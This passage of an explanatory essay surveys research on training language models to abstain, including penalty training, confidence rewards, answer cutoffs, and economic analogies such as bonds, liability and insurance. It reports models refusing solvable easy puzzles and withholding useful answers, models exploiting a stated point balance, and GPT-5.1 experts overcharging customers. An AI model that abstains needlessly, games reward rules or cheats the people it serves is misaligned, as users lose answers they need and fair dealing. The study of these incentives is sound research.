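| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
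| 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 39 |

Fines are limited because offenders cannot pay more than they own. Penalties in reward points have no such limit, but large ones cause other problems in training, including noise. If d, the chance of catching a wrong answer, is 0.1 and a group of eight responses contains two wrong answers and six abstentions, both errors will pass as right about 81% of the time, and training will reinforce them. In the other 19% of cases, training will push hard against at least one error. The average incentive is correct, but the model may need many examples to learn it.

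The other problem is that graders also mark some right answers as wrong. If this happens with chance f, a right answer earns 1 − f(1 + L) on average. With f at 5%, any penalty above 19 makes abstaining better than giving an answer that is certainly right, so the penalty of 39 in the last row would teach the model never to answer. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the grader in their maths experiments rejected some right answers because of how the model had typed a fraction. These false alarms made up between 10% and 21% of the apparent errors, depending on the model, and at most 1.2% of all responses. At a penalty of 10, a false-alarm rate of 1% would cut the average reward for a right answer from 1 to 0.89. It would therefore help to improve the grader before raising the penalty.

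### Training on puzzles with different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of penalty training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained the same small model on the same logic puzzles six times, changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. Unfinished or unreadable responses received half that penalty. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy and the rest were hard.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Wrong answers | Abstention, easy puzzles | Abstention, hard puzzles |
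|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 15% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.5 to 0.83 | below 2% | 5–10% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 0.91 | below 1% | about 10% | above 95% |
| 20 | 0.95 | almost none | almost all | almost all |

In the middle rows, the models behaved as a developer would hope. They abstained mostly on hard puzzles, and their accuracy on the puzzles they answered rose from 84% without a penalty to more than 95%.

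With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training. By step 300 that figure had fallen to about 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues take this recovery as evidence that the model had been learning when to abstain and had not lost its ability to solve the puzzles. With a penalty of 20, abstention on easy puzzles never came back down.

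The deduction for unfinished responses may help explain both results. Before training, the model ran out of space on about 25% of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. At a penalty of 10, each unfinished response lost 5 points, so unfinished attempts alone lowered the average score on easy puzzles by 1.25 points, more than a right answer could earn. Abstaining was therefore the better choice until the model learned to finish its work, and a model that always abstains gets little practice at finishing.

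The penalty also changed the model's written reasoning. Without a penalty, the model would write that it was stuck and then answer anyway, whereas with one it would follow similar remarks with "I don't know". In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues classified, the model referred to time or effort, such as by writing that the puzzle was taking too long. Some of these abstentions were on puzzles the model could have solved. On one puzzle, the model trained at a penalty of 10 always abstained, although the unpenalised model was right 86% of the time.

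### The same penalties on maths and medicine

In a more realistic experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a somewhat larger model, on the two hardest levels of the MATH competition problems. They tested it on 2,538 problems, collecting 16 responses to each.

| Penalty L | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
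| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Errors fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as abstention rose to 34.39%, but the first increase in the penalty lost by far the fewest right answers per error removed. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 errors per hundred problems and lost only 0.9 right answers, which helps any user with H above about 0.17. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors but lost 19 right answers, which helps only users with H above about 7.6.

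The models mostly abstained on the right problems. The model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained at least half the time on 154 problems, and the unpenalised model was right only 34% of the time on those. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained that often on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model was right 75% of the time on those. Abstaining on them was still correct under a penalty of 10, but a user with H = 3 would have lost almost nothing by taking the unpenalised model's answers. A penalty well above H therefore mostly makes the model withhold useful answers.

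The model abstained more on medical questions because it knew less about them. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without a penalty, it got about half of them right. At a penalty of 5, it answered 7% of them and was right on 87% of those. At a penalty of 10, it abstained on 99.6%. No version of the model had reached the 91% accuracy required at that penalty, even on the questions it chose to answer, so abstaining on nearly everything may have been the best it could do. The same pattern held on a second set of medical questions, in a different format, that the model had not trained on.

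An operator can also combine models trained at different penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each maths problem to the most cautious model first and passed it to a less cautious one only after an abstention. The sequence got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, while the unpenalised model needed 16 answers and a majority vote to reach 91.05%. But the last model in the sequence almost never abstained, so errors rose to 10.0%, close to their level without any penalty. Asking one cautious model repeatedly until it answers also loses some of the penalty's protection against errors. On the puzzles, the model trained at a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5% when it had up to 64 chances to answer, but its errors rose from about 3% to 7%.

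### One model for many penalties

Wrong answers harm some users more than others, so developers would prefer one model that adjusts to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better.

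A model that ignores the stated penalty earns the same average reward as it would under a constant penalty of 3.6, which partly explains this failure. The model can earn most of the available reward by learning one level of caution. To earn the rest, it has to learn to adjust its caution to the stated penalty, which is harder.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar result when they drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). Their model refused about as often whatever the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. About one question in a hundred carried a penalty above 99, which may have made the model cautious at every threshold.

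The training algorithm probably contributed to the weak response in this case. Wu and colleagues used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group with only errors and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the penalty. The size affects training only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions. Mohamadi and colleagues left out the division and still saw only a weak response, so the division cannot be the whole cause.

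### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer together with a number q, their stated chance of being right. Their method, RLCR, pays

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

This reward is the binary reward minus the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the result. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. A blind guess with an honest confidence near zero gets a reward near zero whether it is right or wrong, so it works much like an abstention.

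Damani and colleagues prove that this works for other scoring rules that reward honest confidence, provided that the scores have upper and lower limits and the reward for correctness carries enough weight. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, has no lower limit. With it, a model that stated confidence q would receive 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If its best answer had a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer and honestly stating 30% confidence would earn it −0.31 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Deliberate errors would earn more than honest attempts whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

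A model that states its confidence under the Brier reward in effect faces every penalty at once. Wu and colleagues imagine that the model answers at every threshold up to its stated confidence and abstains at every higher one. They rescale the penalty rewards so that, at threshold t, a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets −1 and abstaining gets 2t − 1. The average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly the reward that RLCR uses.

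Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The model answered 62.1% of questions correctly when trained with RLCR and 63.0% when trained with a binary reward. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the binary reward. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the gap averaged 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with the binary reward. On those datasets, training with the binary reward left the model worse calibrated than it was before training.

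Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained this way with their penalty-trained models on the same maths problems. They had it answer only when its stated confidence reached the threshold for each penalty.

| Penalty L | Stated confidence: right | Stated confidence: wrong | Penalty training: right | Penalty training: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 7.4% | 87.6% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 85.8% | 6.1% |
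| 5 | 80.9% | 5.8% | 81.8% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 42.7% | 2.6% | 62.9% | 2.8% |

Penalty training scored higher in every row, and by a wide margin at a penalty of 10. But it used four models, each trained for a single penalty, while the confidence results came from one model. The confidence thresholds could also have been better. At a penalty of 10, the threshold was 0.91, and many right answers had a stated confidence slightly below that. With the lower threshold from the row above, the confidence model would have scored about 23 points per hundred problems instead of 17, compared with 35 for penalty training. A stated confidence can rank answers well and still need adjustment before an operator uses it as a probability.

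### How much to give for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested their reward scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. They trained two small models on four-option medical questions and tested them on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
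|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Both models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Granite stopped answering altogether. Before training, it had answered 47% of the questions correctly. A model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would score best by answering every question at thresholds below 0.47 and none at thresholds above it, and Granite came close to this pattern. Qwen3 started at 67% and could still answer selectively.

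On open-ended maths problems, by contrast, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before reinforcement learning, so there were almost no abstentions to reinforce, and afterwards it never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone.

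*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger model and more questions. It trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions from the CRAG dataset with the help of retrieved documents. The paper reports that a penalty of 1 reduced errors from 43.5% to 19.4%, but 43.5% is the rate before training. When the same model was trained with a reward that treated errors and abstentions alike, it got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost stopped abstaining. The penalised model made 20 fewer errors per hundred questions than that model and lost fewer than 4 right answers. On questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

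Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining and concluded that zero was best. They scored results as the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which sets H to 1. The last column below shows the same results scored with H = 3.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Score if H = 1 | Score if H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
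| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

A user with H = 3 has a threshold of 0.75 and does best with the model trained at that threshold, as the theory predicts. A user with H = 1 does best with the model trained at 0.5, which also matches the theory.

### The case against early penalties

The strongest criticism of penalty training, made by Chen and Li, is that a penalty can make a model stop attempting a task before it has learned the skill. A model in reinforcement learning improves at a task mainly through graded attempts, whereas first-year medical students who choose the question mark ("don't know") on a progress test still learn the material in lectures.

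Their simplified model of training, in which a is the chance of attempting a question, has a second part that lets the chance of success grow with practice:

rate of change of p = κ(1 + L) × a × p(1 − p).

Here κ sets how fast the model learns to solve problems relative to how fast it changes its willingness to try. Attempts become rarer while p is below the threshold t, and fewer attempts slow the growth of p. Whether the model recovers depends on which process is faster. Chen and Li prove that attempts die out exactly when the starting values p₀ and a₀ satisfy p₀ < t and

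t × ln(t/p₀) + (1 − t) × ln[(1 − t)/(1 − p₀)] ≥ −κ × ln(1 − a₀).

The left side measures how far the model's skill is from the threshold, and the right side grows with the share of questions it attempts at the start. With a penalty of 1, κ = 0.5 and a starting success rate of 20%, the left side is about 0.22. If the model starts by attempting half the questions, the right side is 0.35 and the model recovers. If it starts by attempting a quarter, the right side is only 0.14, so its attempts die out and its success rate stalls at about 31%. With no penalty, attempts never die out in this mathematical model, whatever the starting values. In the puzzle experiment, the surge and recovery at a penalty of 10 and the collapse at 20 seem to fall on opposite sides of this boundary.

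Chen and Li tested the idea by adding penalties to their maths experiment with a tight limit on response length. The last column of the table applies H = 3 to their results on the DAPO problems.

| Training | Right | Wrong | User's result if H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 10.6% | −3.2 |
| Binary reward | 41.4% | 18.9% | −15.3 |
| Penalty of 0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | −13.0 |
| Penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | −1.2 |
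| Binary reward, then a cutoff | 33.9% | 7.1% | 12.6 |

Training with a penalty of 1 barely changed the model's results. It led to fewer errors than the binary reward, but removed nearly all the gain in right answers. The model ran out of space on 58% of the problems, compared with 36% with the binary reward.

These results are less damaging to penalties in general than they first appear. An unfinished response scored 0 in this experiment, so the model could avoid the penalty by rambling until it reached the limit. Mohamadi and colleagues penalised unfinished responses, and their penalty of 1 reduced right answers on maths by less than one percentage point. Their model was also much better at its task from the start. The simplified theory doesn't fully explain the DAPO result either, because about 73% of the untrained model's attempts there were already right, well above the threshold of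 0.5. Chen and Li reply that individual hard problems can fall below the threshold even when the average is above it. They also trained only one model for each penalty, compared with two for the binary reward.

### Solving first and abstaining afterwards

Chen and Li's alternative, the last row of the table, separates the two tasks.

1. The developer trains the model with a binary reward and then stops changing it.
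2. The model answers a few hundred problems with known solutions. Software gives each answer an uncertainty score, based on how improbable the model found the words it was writing. The score averages the most surprising tenth of the answer.
3. The developer sets a cutoff that lets through only a chosen number of the wrong answers.
4. In use, the software withholds any answer whose score reaches the cutoff.

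With 300 test problems and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff lets through at most 18 wrong answers. Chen and Li prove that the expected share of new problems with a wrong answer is then at most 19/301, or 6.3%, if the new problems come from the same source as the test problems. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, though most of its answers will be withheld. Unlike a confidence threshold, it limits errors as a share of all problems. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the method cut errors from 30.3% to 5.8%, but only 16.7% of the problems received a right answer. About 74% of the answers that got through were right, so a user with H = 3 would still have been slightly better off without them.

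The comparison with penalties is fair only if the penalised models get a cutoff too. When Chen and Li gave them one, the binary-trained model still scored higher. With one point deducted per error, it scored 26.8 on DAPO, against 19.6 for the model trained with a penalty of 1. On Omni-MATH the lead was small, 10.8 against 8.3. But when responses could be twice as long, the penalised model kept 4 percentage points more right answers on Omni-MATH after the same procedure.

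Other work supports separating the decision to answer from the training. PPO's estimate of the expected reward can also serve as a confidence score. Wu and colleagues found that on very hard maths problems this estimate had a calibration error of 0.06, compared with 0.18 for their model's stated confidence. On factual questions the estimate was worse, with an error of 0.67 compared with 0.46. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) applies the rule while the model is still working. A small program estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state and stops the response when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining, which also saves computing time.

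With a separate rule, an operator who decides that errors are more serious can lower the cutoff without retraining the model, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues needed a new training run for each penalty. But the cutoff does not work reliably on new material. When Chen and Li set it on DAPO and applied it to Omni-MATH with a smaller model, every finished answer passed, and errors reached 9.8% with the shorter limit and 12.8% with the longer one, against a target of 6.5%. The operator therefore needs a few hundred problems with trustworthy solutions for each new kind of question, which are easy to find in mathematics but much harder to find in open-ended work.

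## Bonds: making someone put up a stake

When nobody can test answers in advance, it may be possible to make someone pay if an answer proves wrong. Courts do something similar with defendants. *The Bail System*, an economic analysis of US practice, explains that courts typically set a bond before releasing defendants, who post assets and lose them if they fail to appear for trial. A professional bondsman can also post the bond for them.

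Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, applied the idea to officials who might take bribes. They proposed, among other things, checking on officials' conduct and paying them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would have something to lose. Suppose a bribe is worth 1,000 and the government catches one bribe-taker in ten. The job must then be worth 10,000 more than the alternatives, because a 10% chance of losing 10,000 cancels the gain from the bribe. Becker and Stigler note that the government can recover the cost of the higher pay by charging an entrance fee. An official who pays 10,000 to join, and earns it back by staying honest, has in effect posted a bond.

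A larger bond can make up for a lower chance of detection, as a larger fine can in Becker's earlier analysis. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986), in *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?*, point out that employers should therefore watch almost nobody and demand enormous bonds, since watching workers costs money and demanding a larger bond does not. In practice, employers do nearly the opposite. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, estimate that about 7% of US private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors in 1983, while explicit bonds were rare.

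Something must therefore limit the size of bonds. Dickens and his co-authors give more weight to legal limits on penalty clauses and to the damage that harsh punishments do to morale than to workers' lack of cash. They doubt that lack of cash is the whole explanation, because most workers have some savings and employers don't ask for even that much.

### A deposit sets the same threshold as a penalty

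Suppose an agent deposits B points before each question. The holder returns the deposit if the answer is right or if the agent abstains, and keeps it if the answer is wrong. A right answer also earns 1 point. The agent then has B + 1 points after a right answer, B after abstaining and 0 after a wrong answer, so the confidence threshold is

(B − 0) / (B + 1 − 0) = B/(1 + B).

A penalty of B gives the same threshold. With B = 3, the three payoffs are 4, 3 and 0, which are also the scores in the linear scheme that never goes below zero.

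An agent can deposit only what it has, so if it has at most W to lose, no rule can enforce a threshold above W/(1 + W). A threshold of 0.9 needs 9 points at stake, and 0.99 needs 99. An agent with only 3 points will answer whenever it is more than 75% sure, even if the rules set the penalty at 99.

This limit assumes that a right answer earns 1 point. A principal could enforce a threshold of 0.9 with a stake of 1 point by cutting the reward for a right answer to one ninth of a point, but an agent who has to work to find the answer might then not try.

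### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies people and firms who cannot fully pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electricity company worth $100 million might spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage.

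The problem is less severe when liability depends on how the person behaved. Suppose an accident would do 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 5 would cut its probability from 20% to 10%. The precaution is worth taking because it prevents 10 of harm on average. Under strict liability, the owner pays for every accident, so an owner with assets of 30 would save only 3 on average by taking the precaution and would skip it. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only after failing to take proper care. Taking the precaution then removes the owner's whole liability, which averages 6, so the owner takes it. In this example, the negligence rule lowers the assets an owner must have for the precaution to be worth its cost from 50 to 25.

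Under a similar rule for answering questions, the agent would lose the deposit only if it gave a wrong answer without doing a required check, such as looking up a source. This rule would need a smaller stake, but someone would have to verify that the agent did the check. An operator can log lookups, which is much easier than establishing afterwards how sure a model was.

### One point left

A balance that carries over between questions creates another problem. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points, but a model has only 1 point left when it reaches the last question. It can lose only that point, so its confidence threshold for answering falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Raising the official penalty to 99 would not change this. When the managers of a nearly insolvent bank take risks for this reason, economists call it gambling for resurrection. The owners of an indebted firm have the same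 motive.

If there are more questions to come, and a model with no points may not answer them, the model also has its future earnings to lose. Let F be the number of points it expects to earn later on average, and suppose for simplicity that F is the same after a right answer as after an abstention. When a wrong answer would wipe out the balance W, the threshold is

(W + F)/(1 + W + F).

| Points left, W | Expected later earnings, F | Threshold |
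|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 98 | 0.99 |

The threshold matches the intended 0.9 only when F is 8. With less future reward at stake, the model sometimes answers when its confidence is below 0.9, and with more at stake, it sometimes abstains when its confidence is above 0.9.

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues prove that both distortions arise in a more general setting. Their agent has a budget, collects gains and losses, and must stop when the budget reaches zero. When its budget is small, the agent ignores large losses if little time is left and puts survival first if a lot of time is left. When its budget is large enough, it chooses the action with the best average result.

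Their main example is an assistant whose budget is a user's patience. A detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and gains 10, but otherwise loses 100. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and otherwise loses 20. A request for more information always gains 1. The moderate answer has the highest average gain, at 7, compared with 4.5 for the detailed answer and 1 for the request. But if the assistant has 10 left and one round to go, it can lose at most 10. The averages become 9 for the detailed answer and 8 for the moderate one, so the assistant chooses the detailed answer, which could do the most harm. With a low budget and many rounds ahead, it keeps asking for more information.

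Jarne Ornia and his co-authors conclude that larger penalties can't solve this problem, because the agent never bears them. The principal has to reward an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome. Abstaining qualifies because it never produces a wrong answer. On the last question, a credit of 0.8 for abstaining would restore the threshold of 0.9. The principal could also bar any agent that has fewer points than the full penalty, but that would stop a model with 1 point left from answering even when it was 99% sure.

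### What a model can put at stake

A language model owns nothing, so it isn't obvious what it could deposit. Gabison and Xian (2025) make the related point in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent by reward or punishment must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

In training, a deposit of points works the same way as a penalty, since the B points that every response starts with cancel out. Wealth doesn't limit the size of the deposit either, because the developer can issue as many reward points as it likes. The resurrection problem would appear only if the developer carried one balance across several questions and didn't let it fall below zero. Giving a fresh deposit for each question avoids this.

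A balance described in a prompt has no actual consequences for the model, and neither do the payoffs that Zong and colleagues stated in their prompts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five models from 2025 or earlier with a small game that uses such a balance. The model starts with $1 and can choose a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a golden coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The game ends if the money runs out.

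With three rounds to play, the golden coin is the better first choice because the average final balance is $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all chose gold. With ten rounds to play, the same models chose silver. The two models without extended reasoning chose silver in both games. The three reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly.

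Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer these runs as an illustration rather than a statistical result. The runs suggest that a capable model can find and exploit the gap in a stated bond. Telling a model "you have 1 point left" may therefore encourage guessing where simply stating the penalty would not.

Money posted by a developer or operator has a more direct effect, because companies own assets and choose which model to train and deploy. The maths experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, which trained one model at several penalties, can illustrate this. Suppose a company earns 1 for each right answer and forfeits a fixed amount for each wrong one. The table shows its net earnings per hundred problems.

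| Forfeit per wrong answer | Model trained with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 81.8 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| 9 | −14.5 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 38.1 |

A company with nothing at stake would deploy the model that guesses. With 3 at stake per error, it would choose the model trained with a penalty of 1, and with 9 at stake, the most cautious one. The model does not need to understand the bond. But the judgment-proof problem applies to the company, perhaps more severely than to a single professional, because one flawed model may repeat the same error for many customers at once.

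### A liability rule for language-model experts

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested language models under a liability rule. GPT-5.1 played both sides of a market in which sellers know better than buyers what buyers need, as in car repair or medicine. Each market had four sellers, called experts, and four customers. Each customer had either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and solving it was worth 10. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. Customers could see the prices but didn't know which treatment they needed, and they could stay out of the market for a payoff of 1.6.

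Without any rules, experts with no stated objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, which averaged about 8. A customer who bought would have had an even chance of a solution worth 10, and so would have lost 3 on average. No customers bought. When the liability rule required experts to solve the customer's problem, every customer bought, and each gained 2 at a price of 8.

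The experts still overcharged. The rule required them to solve the problem but let them bill for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one, and experts with no stated objective or a self-interested one did so whenever they could. In theory, competition should have brought the price down to 5.

This is weaker evidence for bonds than it may appear, because the experts did not weigh a possible fine against the gain from cheating. The rules removed the option of leaving a big problem unsolved. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of that rule is software that withholds low-confidence answers, not a deposit. Erlei and Meub also tested liability only in single-round markets.

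They did test reputation over 16 rounds, without liability. A reputation resembles a bond because an expert who cheats may lose later business. That possible loss adds to the expert's stake, as F does in the running balance. When customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, total income rose from 234 to 322 for experts with no stated objective, but fell for self-interested ones. Customers kept buying from experts who had cheated them as long as the price was low, so cheating lost the experts little business.

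Changing the experts' instructions had a larger effect. Experts told to care about fairness, or about the total payoff, almost never left a big problem untreated. In the single-round market without rules, though, only those told to care about the total payoff attracted customers, by charging less than their costs.

### Developer or operator

To put a company's money at stake, the law must decide which company is liable. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for the developer with liability for the operator, meaning the doctor, lawyer or engineer who uses the system. In the paper's model, the operator chooses between a safe course and a risky one, such as surgery, that may harm a client. The AI system's advice is either reliable or a hallucination, which the paper represents as a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the advice,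 which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but operators cannot observe how much it spends.

If the operator is liable, it checks the advice exactly when checking is worth the cost. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see.

When the developer is liable, it has a reason to invest in reliability. Suppose the risky course is dangerous 40% of the time and would then do 10 units of harm. A hallucinating system approves a dangerous course half the time, so each extra percentage point of reliability saves the developer 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.02 in expected damages. If operators check the advice and catch three quarters of the hallucinations, the saving falls to 0.005. Good checking by operators therefore weakens the developer's incentive to improve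 the system.

Developer liability also distorts the operator's choices. An operator who can make the developer pay for any harm may follow advice without checking it. De Chiara and colleagues find that an operator with a reputation to protect may instead avoid the system altogether, because they foresee that they won't bother to check its advice. Using the system with checks would have been better.

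They conclude that operator liability is preferable only when getting operators to check is essential. Once the basic technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary, the developer should be liable. The right rule may therefore change as models improve, and the change may not be smooth. Better technology can lead operators to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile.

They also consider a compromise under which operators are not liable if they checked the advice. This requires a court to establish what the operator did, as a negligence rule does. Wealth also matters here. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier (2005), who studied harm that a product's users cause to others and found that it may be desirable to make the manufacturer pay whatever the users cannot.

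Existing law does not treat AI systems uniformly. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Gabison and Xian explain that US law usually applies strict liability to products and a reasonable-care standard to services, and that software has features of both. Developers may resist open-ended liability because they can't foresee how customers will use their systems. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and customers divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have settled who is liable by default.

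Some companies have accepted liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material that its AI software generated. De Chiara and colleagues argue that such a promise can attract customers and also commit the company to preventing infringements, since it will have to pay for them.

### Insurance, staking and who judges an error

Governments could require anyone who deploys an AI system to hold enough assets to cover the harm it might do. Shavell objects that such rules exclude too many people. A chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars in damage but cause only $100,000 on average. A rule demanding assets of $2 million would shut out owners who are willing and able to pay the average cost.

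Insurance needs much less money up front than a bond, so the wealth limit almost disappears. If an insurer charges the expected harm of each answer, (1 − p)H, the agent's average gain from answering equals the user's, so the agent does best to answer only when p is above the user's threshold. If H is 99 and the agent is 99.5% sure, the premium is about 0.5, whereas a bond would tie up 99.

The scheme depends on the insurer knowing p. If it charged a flat annual fee, further guesses would add nothing to the agent's bill and the threshold would return to 0. Shavell proves more generally that fully insured people take proper care if the insurer can observe their care and adjust the premium, and otherwise take none. People whose assets wouldn't cover the harm they might cause also have little reason to insure voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium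 pays for losses the victim would otherwise bear. That is an argument for compulsory insurance, but Shavell (2005) warns again in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it weakens incentives when insurers cannot observe care.

An AI system is in one respect easier to insure than a person, because an insurer can test it on thousands of questions and base the premium on its error rate. The developer then has a reason to train the model to abstain. But the test questions may differ from those that customers ask. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched insurance, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Insurance that pays only when performance declines does little about a model that has guessed from the start.

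Blockchain developers already use forfeitable deposits, or stakes, to keep network participants honest. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for AI agents that deal with strangers, lets users choose how to verify an agent's work. In one option, other participants put up stakes and rerun the task. This can expose an agent that did not do the work it charged for, but it is less useful against hallucinations because the same model may well repeat its mistake.

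These schemes all need someone to decide whether an answer was wrong, and that person may have an interest in the result. Dickens and colleagues point out that a firm holding a worker's bond has a strong incentive to call the worker a shirker and keep the money. Giving forfeited bonds to charity does not fully solve this, because the employer can still threaten to declare a fault unless the worker accepts lower pay. Dickens and colleagues doubt that this temptation is the main limit on bonds for typical employers, but it could be a serious one for AI. A user who receives the deposit gains by disputing correct answers, and a developer who rules on complaints gains by rejecting them.

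Large bonds, like large penalties, also need a judge that very rarely rejects right answers. A program can nearly meet that standard for arithmetic, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether legal advice was wrong.

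## Clawbacks: taking back the reward when an error is found

Under a clawback, the agent receives the reward as soon as its answer passes a first check, but has to return it if a later check finds the answer wrong. Unlike a bond, a clawback doesn't require the agent to put up a stake before answering. Clawbacks suit errors that take time to appear, such as a badly drafted contract clause that nobody notices until there is a dispute.

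Banks have the same problem with bonuses, because a trade can look profitable for years before it loses money. Bebchuk (2009) describes how banks' standard pay arrangements protected executives from part of the downside of their risk-taking. A bank can hold a bonus back for several years and cancel it if results deteriorate, or pay it at once and reclaim it later.

US stock exchanges have required listed companies to have a clawback policy since late 2023, under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2022. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must reclaim any bonus from the previous three years that its executives received because of the error, even if they did nothing wrong. An executive who received $500,000, but would have received $300,000 on the corrected figures, repays $200,000 and ends up no worse off than if the accounts had been right from the start.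 The rule also does not cover a gamble that the company reported correctly and that later failed.

### How to fake a good record

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds. Most charge a yearly fee of 1% or 2% of the money they manage, plus a bonus that is usually 20% of any return above a benchmark. Many disclose their returns to investors but not how they earned them. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no skill can exploit this arrangement by selling insurance against rare events.

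Suppose the manager wants to beat a safe investment by 10% in a year. Ignoring interest, the method works like this:

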